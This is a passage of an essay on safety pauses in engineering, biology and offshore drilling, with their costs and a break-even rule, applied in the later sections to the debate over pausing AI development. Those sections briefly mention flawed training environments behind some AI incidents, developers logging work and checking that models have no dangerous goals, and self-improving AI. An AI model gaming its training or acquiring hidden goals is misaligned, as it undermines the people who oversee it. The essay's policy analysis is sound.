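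In August 1907 Cooper's representative at the site, Norman McLure, reported that steel plates in one of the main compression members were bending. Several of the contractor's people thought the plates had been bent from the start. McLure had measured one rib three-quarters of an inch out of line, and just over a week later it was two and a quarter inches out. On 29 August he took the train to New York and persuaded Cooper to stop the work. Their telegram reached the contractor's office in Pennsylvania at 1:15 that afternoon, but men were still on the bridge when it fell about four hours later, and 75 of them died.

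A royal commission found that nothing done in the last two days could have saved the bridge, though better judgement might have saved the men. It also found that engineers knew too little about large steel columns to design such a bridge economically, and could have built a safe one only by using much more steel. Nobody had made the special tests that the design required. *How Engineers Lose Touch*, in Invention & Technology, quotes a commentator who complained that engineers had applied the rules for ordinary columns to enormous ones. He wrote that they knew the steel, but "we do not know the composite, the structure".

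### Is there a thirty-year cycle?

The gaps between the five dates are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years, which looks too regular to be chance. If the first and last dates were fixed and the other three were placed at random in the 123 years between them, all four gaps would fall within three years of their average only about once in 2,150 tries.

That calculation assumes nobody selected the collapses. If there were 25 other bad collapses in the period, about one of the 2,300 ways to choose three of them would, on average, be this regular by luck. Sibly and Walker had 143 accidents to draw on. They chose by the kind of failure, not by date, which limited their freedom, but whether a collapse is of the right kind is often debatable.

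In 1891, for example, a railway bridge built by Gustave Eiffel's company collapsed at Münchenstein in Switzerland, killing more than 70 people. The engineer who investigated found that the standard formula for buckling needed correcting for slender bars. This sounds much like a method used beyond its limits, but the date falls near the middle of a gap in the list. The Tay Bridge is on the list, although none of its spans was longer than engineers had built before. The president of the court of inquiry called it "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained", which describes poor work at least as well as a new kind of behaviour.

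A forecast is a fairer test, because nobody can choose the evidence in advance. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters*, Petroski predicted in 1993 that a major cable-stayed bridge would fail catastrophically in or around 2000. The deck of such a bridge hangs from cables that run straight to its towers. He had good reasons. Engineers first intended these bridges for spans of up to 1,200 feet, but by the 1990s the spans were approaching 3,000 feet, as he wrote for AISC. The cables also vibrated unexpectedly, especially in rain. On the Dong Ting Lake Bridge in China, they swung by as much as four feet.

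No completed cable-stayed bridge had failed catastrophically by 2004, so Petroski counted the swaying footbridges in Paris and London as the failure he had predicted. They fit his account of the cause, since their designers had ignored the sideways force of walkers, but they were not the type of bridge he had named, and neither fell down. In 2006 he allowed that the predicted failure might be late. When an interstate highway bridge collapsed in Minneapolis in 2007, he said the date "might still be in the range", according to Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of*.

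Brady reports that Petroski later excluded the Minneapolis bridge from the cycle, because its connecting plates were too small and its failure involved no new behaviour. Yet Petroski (2016), in *“Good Enough” Bridges Aren’t Good Enough*, lists it with Tacoma as an example. The forecast is very hard to get wrong if both a footbridge in 1999 and a highway bridge in 2007 can fulfil it.

Petroski expects the next test around 2030, and cable-stayed bridges are still his main candidate. In 2018 a tower of a cable-stayed bridge under construction in Colombia fell, killing nine or ten workers. According to Bridgeweb, the investigators blamed a mistaken assumption about the strength of a diaphragm. Supporters of the cycle have tended to decide in hindsight whether a failure like this was an ordinary design error or an early sign of trouble with this type of bridge.

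### The warning signs are more useful

Sibly also described the conditions in which the collapses happened, and this part of his work has lasted better. *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* lists four signs, several of which usually appeared together: longer spans, more slender structures, growing confidence in analysis and a falling safety factor.

The Dee girders had the longest span of their type and a safety factor of only 1.5. The Quebec Bridge combined a record span with unusually high stresses. According to Brady, the deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge, which opened nine years earlier. The signs fit the Comet only partly, because its nominal safety factor was higher than the rules required. An engineer watching only for falling safety factors would have been reassured.

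Many successful structures also show these signs. Cable-stayed bridges grew longer and more slender for decades, and engineers dealt with their vibrations by tying cables together and fitting dampers. The bridges may never have been in serious danger, or the engineers may have prevented a disaster by heeding the warnings. Petroski worries that the repairs have made designers too confident that they can fix any problem later. The signs are therefore a good reason to test a design, but a weak reason to predict its collapse or to stop building every bridge of its type.

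Such tests depend on engineers hearing about trouble elsewhere. In *Bridge Failures and Lessons Learnt*, Fish (2025) argues that similar but smaller incidents precede every failure, sometimes on another bridge in another country. He recommends sharing reports of them, as American aviation does. "Every failure" is probably too strong, and the numbers in his diagram of small and large incidents are only illustrative. But reporting is clearly better than waiting for a set date in one respect, because it can draw attention to a fault while the structure is still standing. People still have to act on the reports, and Fish notes that there were obvious warnings before a partly built footbridge collapsed in Miami in 2018.

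### What gave a stop its force

Owners could stop most quickly. BOAC could withdraw its Comets the day after the Elba crash because it needed nobody's agreement. Cooper had nearly as much authority over the Quebec Bridge on paper, but he was in New York, and the order to stop did not get the workers off the bridge before it collapsed.

Unlike an owner, an authority that certifies aircraft can ground planes that belong to others. When the minister withdrew the Comet's certificate, airlines that relied on it could not choose to keep flying the plane. But officials must be willing to use this power, and Elwood Quesada was unwilling to ground the Electra. Owners can also face pressure from competitors. Northwest's rivals talked its president out of grounding his own fleet.

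In Britain, the minister had power only over the box girder road bridges he owned. According to Hansard (1971), his department would pay to strengthen those bridges and contribute to the cost of strengthening others on principal roads, but the remaining owners would have to pay for the work themselves. Some of the authorities he could not compel to act would therefore bear the full cost of fixing any fault they found. He also left each check to the office that had designed the bridge, with outside help where appropriate. This was quick because those engineers knew the design, but it relied on them to find their own mistakes.

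A government can use its research funding to stop work quickly without passing a new law, as the United States did in 2014 and 2025. This does not work on people who pay for their own experiments, as the Boston University case showed, and it gives officials no direct control over laboratories abroad.

Scientists' concern for their reputations was the main force behind the short moratoria of 1974 and 2012, and it has helped keep biologists from working on mirror bacteria. This pressure works best in a small academic field, and a field may not stay small or academic. Genentech was founded less than two years after the 1974 letter, so a moratorium of several years would have had to restrain firms that did not depend on grants or other academics' approval.

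A pause was also easier to enforce in engineering than in laboratory science. An owner can close a bridge, and an authority can ground a fleet, but nobody can withdraw a published laboratory method from everyone who has read it. As a result, enforcement was weakest for the hazards people thought could spread furthest.

### Questions, procedures and open ends

When people had to answer a physical question before restarting, they generally did. Investigators at Farnborough found out why the Comet broke up, Lockheed found out why the Electra's wings failed, and Arup measured the force that walkers exert. In each case engineers could reproduce the danger safely, in a tank, in a wind tunnel or with a controlled crowd. They could also use the answer to decide what to repair, so they had a practical reason to keep looking.

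The 2014 virus pause also began with a question, but officials settled for a review procedure. This can be a reasonable substitute when an answer may take decades, as long as someone keeps working on the question. However, the people who most wanted an answer need it much less once experiments resume.

The recombinant DNA moratorium and the Comet's first withdrawal both ended before the questions that prompted them were answered. The biologists' restart was safer because they worked under restrictions designed to limit the effects of a mistake. When the Comet returned to service, its passengers bore the whole risk that the modifications had missed the cause of the crash.

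The box girder committee set a test that a particular bridge could pass or fail, which was something between answering a question and following a procedure. Even the design rules that the government accepted in July 1973 were still "interim" (Hansard, 1973). Bridges could reopen under imperfect rules because each had a definite standard to meet.

Conditions that named no test were harder to use. In 1847 the Railway Commissioners wanted companies to strengthen doubtful bridges but did not define how strong the bridges had to be. The scientists who oppose making mirror bacteria have raised the question of whether the danger is extraordinary, but have not specified what evidence would settle it. They could start with the immune experiments that several of them want, agreeing before the results arrive which findings would count as reassuring and who would judge them.

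## What the pauses cost and what they bought

Finding a fault usually cost much less than repairing it or waiting. Lockheed spent about ten times as much on strengthening the Electra as on working out why its wings broke. Stephenson's experiments were cheap, although they helped delay a whole railway.

The harm from a delay depends partly on whether people can make up the loss later. An oil company can pump next year what it leaves in the ground this year, but an airline cannot sell last month's empty seats, and a drug that arrives late cannot help patients who died waiting for it. A firm can also lose its place in the market during a delay. According to Time, de Havilland was starting on eleven orders for the Comet 3, worth $25 million, when the Comet was grounded. It finished only one Comet 3. Rules made during a pause can also outlast the reason for them, as some of the early limits on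 recombinant DNA did.

The table gives the main figures from the earlier cases, in the money of the day.

| Case | Finding out | Repairs and other known losses | Time | What nobody counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britannia tubes | £5,300 | None recorded | Nearly 2 years, in part | Income from a late railway |
| Comet, from April 1954 | Mixed up with state aid to the maker | $280,000 a week in BOAC fares | 4½ years | Orders lost because of the delay |
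| Electra speed limit | $2.5 million | About $25 million | Over 9 months | Slower schedules, lost passengers |
| Box girder bridges | Part of £2.28 million for research | From £5,000 to about £7 million a bridge | Varied | Drivers' time |
| Millennium Bridge | Not known | About $8.9 million | 20 months | Longer walks, lost visitors |
| Recombinant DNA | Not known | No figure | 7 months, then years of rules | Medicines that came later |
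| Virus funding, 2014 | About $1 million | 21 projects stopped, 10 later exempted | 3 years | Findings that came late or never |

Most of the repair bills came from the flaws rather than from pausing. The Electra, for example, needed stronger wings whether or not anyone slowed it down. The pauses themselves mainly took time, and hardly anyone put a price on that. Even the repair figures are uncertain. In 1977 ministers gave Parliament two prices for strengthening the Severn Bridge's box girders, first about £564,000 and then, a few months later, £538,500 (Hansard, 1977).

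### The halt on deepwater drilling, 2010

Economists forecast the cost of one pause while it was under way, and another economist measured its effects afterwards. On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded while working on a BP well about 50 miles off Louisiana. Eleven people died, and the well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. From 30 May the US government stopped new drilling in more than 500 feet of water for a planned six months. The order idled 33 rigs, but wells already producing oil could continue.

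The government gave three reasons for the moratorium, according to the inter-agency report *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010). It wanted time to review safety measures and add new ones. It also wanted the industry to work out how to contain a runaway well in deep water. Finally, all the available spill equipment was in use at BP's well, so nobody could have dealt properly with a second spill.

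Firms that supplied the rigs sued, and in June a federal judge blocked the order, objecting that it treated every rig as dangerous "because one rig failed and although no one yet fully knows why". The government issued a new order in July, defined by equipment type instead of water depth.

The government lifted the deepwater drilling moratorium on 12 October 2010, seven weeks early. Each operator's chief executive now had to certify that the company met all the rules, including new ones on drilling safety. The operator had to show that it could quickly get equipment to contain a blowout, according to the Department of the Interior's *Salazar* (2010). The environmental group NRDC objected in *Feds Lift Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010) that the restart was premature, because "we must know what caused it in the first place". Like the biologists at Asilomar, the government had accepted containment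 measures before it had a full explanation.

### Forecasts made during the fight

Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana said in July that the halt had created "a second economic disaster for the Gulf Coast", according to *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*. Forecasts of job losses in the Gulf states varied almost sixfold.

| Forecast | Jobs lost in the Gulf states |
|---|---|
| Louisiana Mid-Continent Oil and Gas Association | 30,000 to 46,000 |
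| David Dismukes, Louisiana State University | 35,000 |
| Interior Department, preliminary | 23,000 |
| Joseph Mason, Louisiana State University, July | 8,169 |
| Government agencies, September | 8,000 to 12,000 |
| Joseph Mason, September | 19,536 |

Opponents of the halt did not always forecast greater economic harm than its supporters. Mason (2010), in *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium on Offshore Oil and Gas Exploration*, argued strongly against the halt, yet his July estimate was about a third of the Interior Department's. Two months later he more than doubled his estimate.

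The two September forecasts look like rival studies, but they differ by a single assumption. Government economists estimated that drilling companies would spend $1.8 billion less over six months. They also assumed that every $92,136 of spending supports one job for a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

1,800,000,000 / 92,136 ≈ 19,536

This is exactly Mason's September figure. The government then counted only 40 to 60 per cent of those jobs, or 8,000 to 12,000, because firms are slow to dismiss skilled workers they expect to need again soon, and because the clean-up was bringing money into the region. *New Study* (2010), from the oil industry's association, API, described Mason's figure as 40 to 60 per cent higher than the government's, but it was 63 to 144 per cent higher.

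Most earlier forecasts of job losses from the deepwater drilling moratorium had assumed that nearly all the 9,700 rig workers would lose their jobs. The government put the average loss at about 2,000. It had good evidence for a lower figure, since companies told its economists that they were keeping most of their crews, and 41 of the 46 deepwater rigs were still in the Gulf in September. The economics blog Knowledge Problem complained that the government had reached its result "primarily by assumption" (*Estimating Job Losses Due to the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium*). That was true of the exact percentages used in the estimate, and the government economists admitted that they did not know the right ones.

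### What happened to jobs

Early data showed little damage to employment. Between April and July, employment in the five Louisiana parishes (counties) that depended most on offshore drilling rose by 0.7 per cent, the same as in the whole state. By mid-September, only 820 of the more than 300,000 people claiming unemployment benefit in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas were doing so because of the halt.

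Joseph Aldy, a Harvard economist, made a fuller study in *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Oil Drilling Moratorium* (2014). He compared changes in employment and wages in coastal counties with changes elsewhere, so that the national recovery from recession would not distort the result. In Louisiana's coastal parishes, particularly those that relied on oil, employment and wages rose relative to other places. They fell along much of Florida's Gulf coast, where there was no drilling to stop, which suggests that the spill caused the decline there by keeping tourists away.

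Aldy had worked on energy policy in the White House in 2010, so he was not a complete outsider. More importantly, he measured the combined effect of the spill, the halt and the clean-up. BP said it had spent over $8 billion on the response by early September, while drilling companies had cut their spending by only about $1 billion in the first three months. The study therefore cannot rule out job losses from the halt, but it does show that the mass unemployment many people had predicted for coastal Louisiana did not happen.

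Job counts also left out some of the losses, such as the savings that owners used up to keep paying their staff. A survey of 102 Louisiana supply firms, attached to testimony by Adams (2012) in *Effect of the President's FY 2013 Budget and Legislative Proposals*, found that 39 per cent had kept workers but cut their pay or hours, and that 82 per cent of owners had lost personal savings. Trade associations distributed the survey during a campaign for faster permits, so firms in trouble were probably more likely to answer. But the government's economists had also expected small firms to suffer most.

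Some costs continued after the halt. Officials approved an average of three new deepwater wells a month in the winter of 2011–2012, compared with 5.8 in the year before the spill. *Offshore Vessel Operators Suffer As Gulf Oil Output Sags* (Buchanan, 2011) reported that at least ten rigs had moved overseas by the summer of 2011. Companies had told the government that they could not keep idle crews and rigs for much longer than six months. A pause may therefore cost more per month the longer it lasts, and a credible end date can keep that monthly cost down.

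People forecasting the cost of a disputed halt have little besides the industry's past behavior to go on. They tend to assume that firms will stop spending and lay off all their workers, but many firms will wait, do maintenance or find other work. Opponents of the halt also have a reason to publish high figures, and governments have a reason to publish low ones. A forecast that states its assumptions is still useful because readers can check them one at a time, as they could with the two September figures.

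### When a pause pays

A simple rule sets out what people have to estimate. A pause is worth its cost if

p × q × L > c × m

Here p is the chance of a serious flaw, q is the chance that the pause finds it in time to correct it, and L is the loss that correcting it would avoid. The pause costs c per month and lasts m months.

Take an invented example. An aircraft type has a 20 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and a crash caused by that flaw would cost £500 million, including a value for the lives lost. A pause costs £10 million a month, and a four-month pause has a 50 per cent chance of finding the flaw. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.5 × £500 million, or £50 million, against a cost of £40 million. The pause pays, but that does not make four months the right length. Suppose the easiest tests come first, so that each extra month adds less:

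| Months | Chance of finding the flaw | Expected benefit (£m) | Cost (£m) | Net benefit (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 35% | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 46% | 46 | 30 | 16 |
| 4 | 50% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 5 | 52% | 52 | 50 | 2 |
| 6 | 53% | 53 | 60 | −7 |

Any pause of up to five months is better than none, but three months is best. The fourth month adds £4 million of benefit and costs £10 million.

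If a rival keeps selling aircraft during the pause and takes £5 million of business a month from the firm, the firm's cost for a four-month pause rises to £60 million, and the pause is no longer worthwhile for the firm. It is still worthwhile for the public, because the rival gains the business that the firm loses.

A rival also reduces the benefit of a pause if its work could cause the same disaster, as when two laboratories study the same dangerous virus. If there is an even chance that the rival would cause the loss anyway, the expected benefit of one laboratory's pause halves to £25 million, and the pause fails the test for the public too. It passes again if the rival will use what the first laboratory learns.

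The answer also changes if the flaw is likely to cause a minor failure first. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of this, and that the minor failure would cost £10 million and lead engineers to correct the flaw. The average loss from a flaw is then 0.2 × £500 million + 0.8 × £10 million, or £108 million. The expected benefit of the pause drops to about £11 million, so it is better to carry on and watch closely. This example fits the welded ships fairly well, but not the Comet.

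A restriction may be better than either choice. If it costs £2 million a month while the same tests go ahead, four months of it cost £8 million, compared with £40 million for a full stop. With these numbers, the restriction is better than a full stop unless a flawed aircraft would have more than a 64 per cent chance of crashing during those four months. A restriction that removes most of the danger, as the Electra's final speed limit did, keeps the chance well below that.

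The drilling dispute was mainly about how likely other rigs were to have a similar flaw. Mason thought it unlikely, because he blamed the blowout on BP's failure to follow good practice. The government replied that nobody yet understood the cause. If we count the $1.8 billion fall in spending as the cost of the halt and BP's first $8 billion as the cost of another spill, the halt needed about a 23 per cent chance of preventing a spill to break even. The true threshold was probably much lower, because the $8 billion left out most of the later claims and penalties, and money that a company does not spend is not all lost.

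For some hazards the rule gives no useful answer. Fouchier's and his critics' estimates of the chance that his laboratory would start an outbreak differed by a factor of more than three million, so the result would depend almost entirely on which one is used. People can still use the rule to identify which estimate they need to argue about and whether the pause is likely to improve it.

### Repairs, methods and trust

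The most certain benefit of the pauses was the repair. The strengthened Electra never again lost a wing to whirl flutter, and the Millennium Bridge stopped swaying. Drilling companies could benefit from having containment equipment ready without knowing why the next well might fail.

Methods that other people could use were probably worth more in the long run. Britain now tests a complete cabin for fatigue, separately from the strength test, and designers of footbridges can calculate how many walkers a span will tolerate. These methods protect structures built after the pause, so their value is almost impossible to add up, since nobody can list the accidents they prevented. Some of them would have been developed without a full stop. The Electra led to a rule on propeller flutter even though airlines never stopped flying it.

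The evidence on public trust is weaker. BOAC had nineteen Comet 4s on order by December 1955, less than a year after the inquiry reported (Hansard, 1955). But BOAC belonged to the state, which wanted a British jet to succeed, so its order is weak evidence of what other airlines or passengers thought. The drop in traffic after the Boston crash showed that passengers were slow to trust the Electra while its wings were still unrepaired. A pause may earn trust if people can see that the problem has been solved, but in these cases we cannot separate that effect from relief that the accidents had stopped.

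### Who paid and who gained

De Havilland and BOAC bore much of the cost of the Comet's grounding, but taxpayers and other airlines helped. BOAC lost a fifth of the capacity it had planned for the year, and Qantas and South African Airways covered some of its routes. The Ministry of Supply bought 29 Comets for more than £9 million, not counting engines. Thirteen went to the Royal Air Force, and others were used as prototypes or for fatigue tests. In 1956 an MP complained that de Havilland was reporting record profits after the Ministry's "remarkable generosity". The minister answered that the profits came from a much wider group of businesses and that the prices were fair (Hansard, 1956). In 1958 another MP alleged that the government had bought the test aircraft only to rescue the company, which the minister denied (Hansard, 1958).

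De Havilland shared its findings, so other manufacturers got the lessons for free. Boeing may also have gained orders, though how many is disputed. Passengers were much better off because every manufacturer learned about metal fatigue. But a company has less reason to pause if it expects to pay for knowledge its competitors will use, so companies left to themselves will probably pause too rarely. Public funding for the tests can correct this, as can grounding every aircraft with the same suspected fault.

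Officials can also make the opposite mistake and keep a pause going too long. They have a reason to do so if they would be blamed for an accident but not for a delay. A minister who closes a traffic lane, for example, does not bear the delay it causes drivers.

In the Gulf, the costs fell unevenly within the offshore oil industry. The government assumed that an idle rig still cost its operator about $360,000 a day in lease payments, but large companies could afford to wait, while many small suppliers could not. BP set up a $100 million fund for rig workers who lost income, and the government expected them to draw about $40 million of it. The fund did not help boat owners who had no cargo to carry. Fishing towns and hotels along the coast gained some protection from another spill and bore almost none of the cost.

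## How these cases are used in the argument over pausing AI

After the Comet crashes, investigators could trace the failure to particular holes in the metal and to a misleading test, because engineers had designed every part of the aircraft. The developers of a large AI model choose its general structure but don't design it part by part. In a stage called pretraining, a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until it predicts text well. The computer then adjusts the weights again, through reinforcement learning, to make successful answers and actions more likely. Developers can test what the finished model does but can only partly explain why.

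People who want to slow or pause AI see a familiar pattern in its development, with builders scaling up something that works even though they have no theory of where it will fail. Their opponents reply that the most successful pauses involved a single owner or a small academic field, and a question engineers knew how to answer.

### Grace's comparison with Asilomar

Grace wrote her 2015 study of the recombinant DNA moratorium partly to find out whether AI safety work was too ambitious to succeed. She compared the moratorium with AI safety work on six features that Alexander Berger of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, thought made the latter look unpromising. If the biologists had succeeded despite the same difficulties, those difficulties would be a weaker reason to give up on AI safety.

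| Feature | Recombinant DNA | AI in 2015, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the problem | New organisms, but partly familiar dangers | More novel |
| Concern among leading scientists | Strong, though disputed | Weaker |
| Complexity of the prediction | Speculative, across several disciplines | Similar |
| Value of the remedies if the danger is unreal | Low, except for better laboratory safety | Mixed |
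| Chance to learn from mistakes | Poor, because one mistake might be a disaster | Similar |
| Time before the danger | Almost none | 15 years or more |

The biggest difference was that biologists could already do the experiments they feared. That difference has since narrowed. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that models might soon be able to build their successors without human help, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Leading figures have also become more concerned. In September, Amodei had called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

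However, the commercial setting of AI now looks much less like that of recombinant DNA research at the time of Asilomar. Grace reports that the astronomer Martin Rees thought a voluntary agreement would be harder to reach today, because competition is more intense and fields are larger. Berg told her that the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in banning recombinant DNA research. He advised publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public before companies became involved, but in AI, companies already lead the field.

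Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that biologists tended to see danger in other people's experiments but not in their own. Pollack, who first raised the alarm, suspected that he would have explained his worries away if they had been about his own work. This bias is a good reason to doubt any AI pause in which each company judges its own models.

Grace also points out a limit to precautions that only reduce the chance of an accident. Suppose dangerous organisms escape about once a month, and new rules halve the rate. The rules halve the harm if the organisms cause stomach aches, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, they only delay that by about a month. Slowing AI would likewise do little about a danger like that unless people used the time to learn how to remove it.

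### Technologies that people declined to use

The researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases for the AI Impacts project on resisted temptations. The first is geoengineering, here meaning deliberate cooling of the planet. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts its possible benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and its cost at a thousandth of that. The second is nuclear power, which American safety rules made about ten times as expensive to build. The third is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven more candidates that nobody there had investigated.

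The project concludes that social norms, especially when backed by regulation, can hold back technologies worth huge sums. The main weakness in its evidence, which it acknowledges, is that nobody may have been able to collect those sums. No company could have charged everyone who benefited from a cooler climate, whereas AI companies sell what they build. The three cases therefore show more about public restraint than about how a company behaves when it has a profitable product.

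Norms among scientists also seem to work best early. Climate scientists treated geoengineering research as taboo for years. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. AI is well past that stage, and many people have built careers in it.

Nuclear power is a common comparison for AI, but AI Impacts doubts that its lessons fully apply. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant long before it is finished, while a data centre training a powerful model may look much like one updating a search engine. Nuclear risks also grow with the number of plants, since two produce about twice as much waste as one, but a single AI system might endanger the whole world. AI regulation that worked as well as nuclear regulation might therefore still not be good enough.

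The geoengineering case is also a warning for supporters of a pause. Opponents of small experiments argued that nobody had shown the technique to be safe, but they stopped the experiments needed to find out whether it was.

### The six-month letter of 2023

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers, who included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. They cited human cloning and gain-of-function research among the precedents for a pause.

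No leading developer stopped, and Musk started his own AI company that year. Like the flu researchers' 2012 moratorium, the proposal combined a time limit with a call for rules. It did not list anything people had to learn about the models before training could resume.

Some companies instead promised to take stronger precautions as their models became more capable. Anthropic introduced its policy in September 2023. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains that the company had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. The person who led the rewrite says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers had easily got the impression that Anthropic had promised to pause alone under some conditions, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. The company had always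 reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument is sound if rivals would neither pause too nor use what the first company learned. But every leading developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause. Northwest's president faced the same difficulty in 1960, when other airlines talked him out of grounding his Electras.

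### Do people have to build new models to understand them?

Anthropic adds that developers who paused alone would lose their ability to do safety research. This argument draws on a broader claim that people learn how AI behaves by building and using it. The historical cases partly support that claim. Downer credits the safety of airliners to tens of millions of flights. According to AI Impacts, opposition to nuclear plants from about 1970 led engineers to build fewer of them and try fewer small designs, so they were slower to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely. Some effects also appear only at full size, as Galileo's workman knew, so a small model may not show what a large one will do.

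Supporters of a pause reply that engineers can learn from a machine without building the next one. Engineers at Farnborough found the Comet's fault by testing a cabin that had already flown. AI developers already have many models whose behaviour they cannot fully explain, and a pause only on training more capable ones would leave these available for study. That would avoid the problem seen in geoengineering, where the pause also held back research needed to understand the technology.

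The reply seems the stronger argument if a pause lasts several months, but it would weaken over several years because researchers might learn all they can from today's models about later ones. A company could also train a new model and delay deploying it while people examine it, which would provide evidence from a full-size model.

### The trigger

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met one of the thresholds in its policy, the one for AI that speeds up AI research. A company can meet this threshold by having models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Alternatively, it can "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would have reached without significant help from AI, as long as automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

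In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, and because each year's gain multiplies the last, the combined gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the announcement in an amended share prospectus and compared it with earlier drafts. In October the company had warned that it might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. Acting on a forecast is therefore reasonable, because the research that caused an acceleration is over by the time measurements show it.

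METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff over about 11 weeks. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI itself. METR also calculated from Anthropic's August risk report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of two. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

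Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. De Havilland could publish what it learned about fatigue because the knowledge made other aircraft safer without making them much more competitive, whereas evidence about the dangers of AI may also show developers how to advance it.

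Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The company says it will take on ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, systematically assess its models' behaviour, and publish reports reviewed by an outside expert. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the commitment at this threshold as a commitment to pursue goals in a separate roadmap, and Anthropic calls those goals public targets rather than hard commitments. Anthropic recommends that all developers at this stage make a strong case that their models have not acquired dangerous goals, but it will not commit to doing so unilaterally.

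A leading company expects its technology to improve at an unprecedented rate, while its chief executive says that safety work needs time to catch up. This is the best evidence for the comparison with the bridge builders. There have been smaller warnings too. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. It is hard to judge in advance whether these warnings resemble the sagging girder at the Dee or only the countless harmless faults that Downer describes.

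### Who could make developers stop

A company can delay its own work. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The delay resembles the Comet's first withdrawal more than its second, because the company plans a set of improvements and will itself decide when they are good enough.

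Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the field before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. If a company finished such a model every 90 days, its researchers would be limited to the previous model about a sixth of the time with a 14-day wait and two-thirds of the time with a 60-day wait.

Only a handful of American companies lead the field, which should make an agreement easier. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slowdown. That timing is a good reason to want someone else to enforce the slowdown, though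 it doesn't refute Amodei's argument.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes laws that would require testing, outside evaluators working in each company, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. He also defends staying in the lead because other companies can copy the leader's example. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a leader also pushes its rivals to race harder, and that a company could set much the same example from second place.

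Chan and Huamani report that President Trump's administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves, and Lotz notes that states have so far led in regulating AI. A federal law could bind all the competing American companies at once, which no single company can do, but it would not bind developers in China.

Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while restricting its access to advanced chips. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting incidents. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions in the meantime. The historical pauses offer little guidance on how to deal with a rival country. Foreign airlines could not fly the Comet for long without support from its British maker, but a Chinese laboratory can train its own models.

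### What would end a pause

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits on their models' abilities and not cross each limit until people had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Unlike the 2023 letter, his proposal has the form of a pause to build understanding. One measure he suggested for the limits is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

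At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability p to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity, a related measure, is e raised to the power of the loss. Better models score lower on both. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10.

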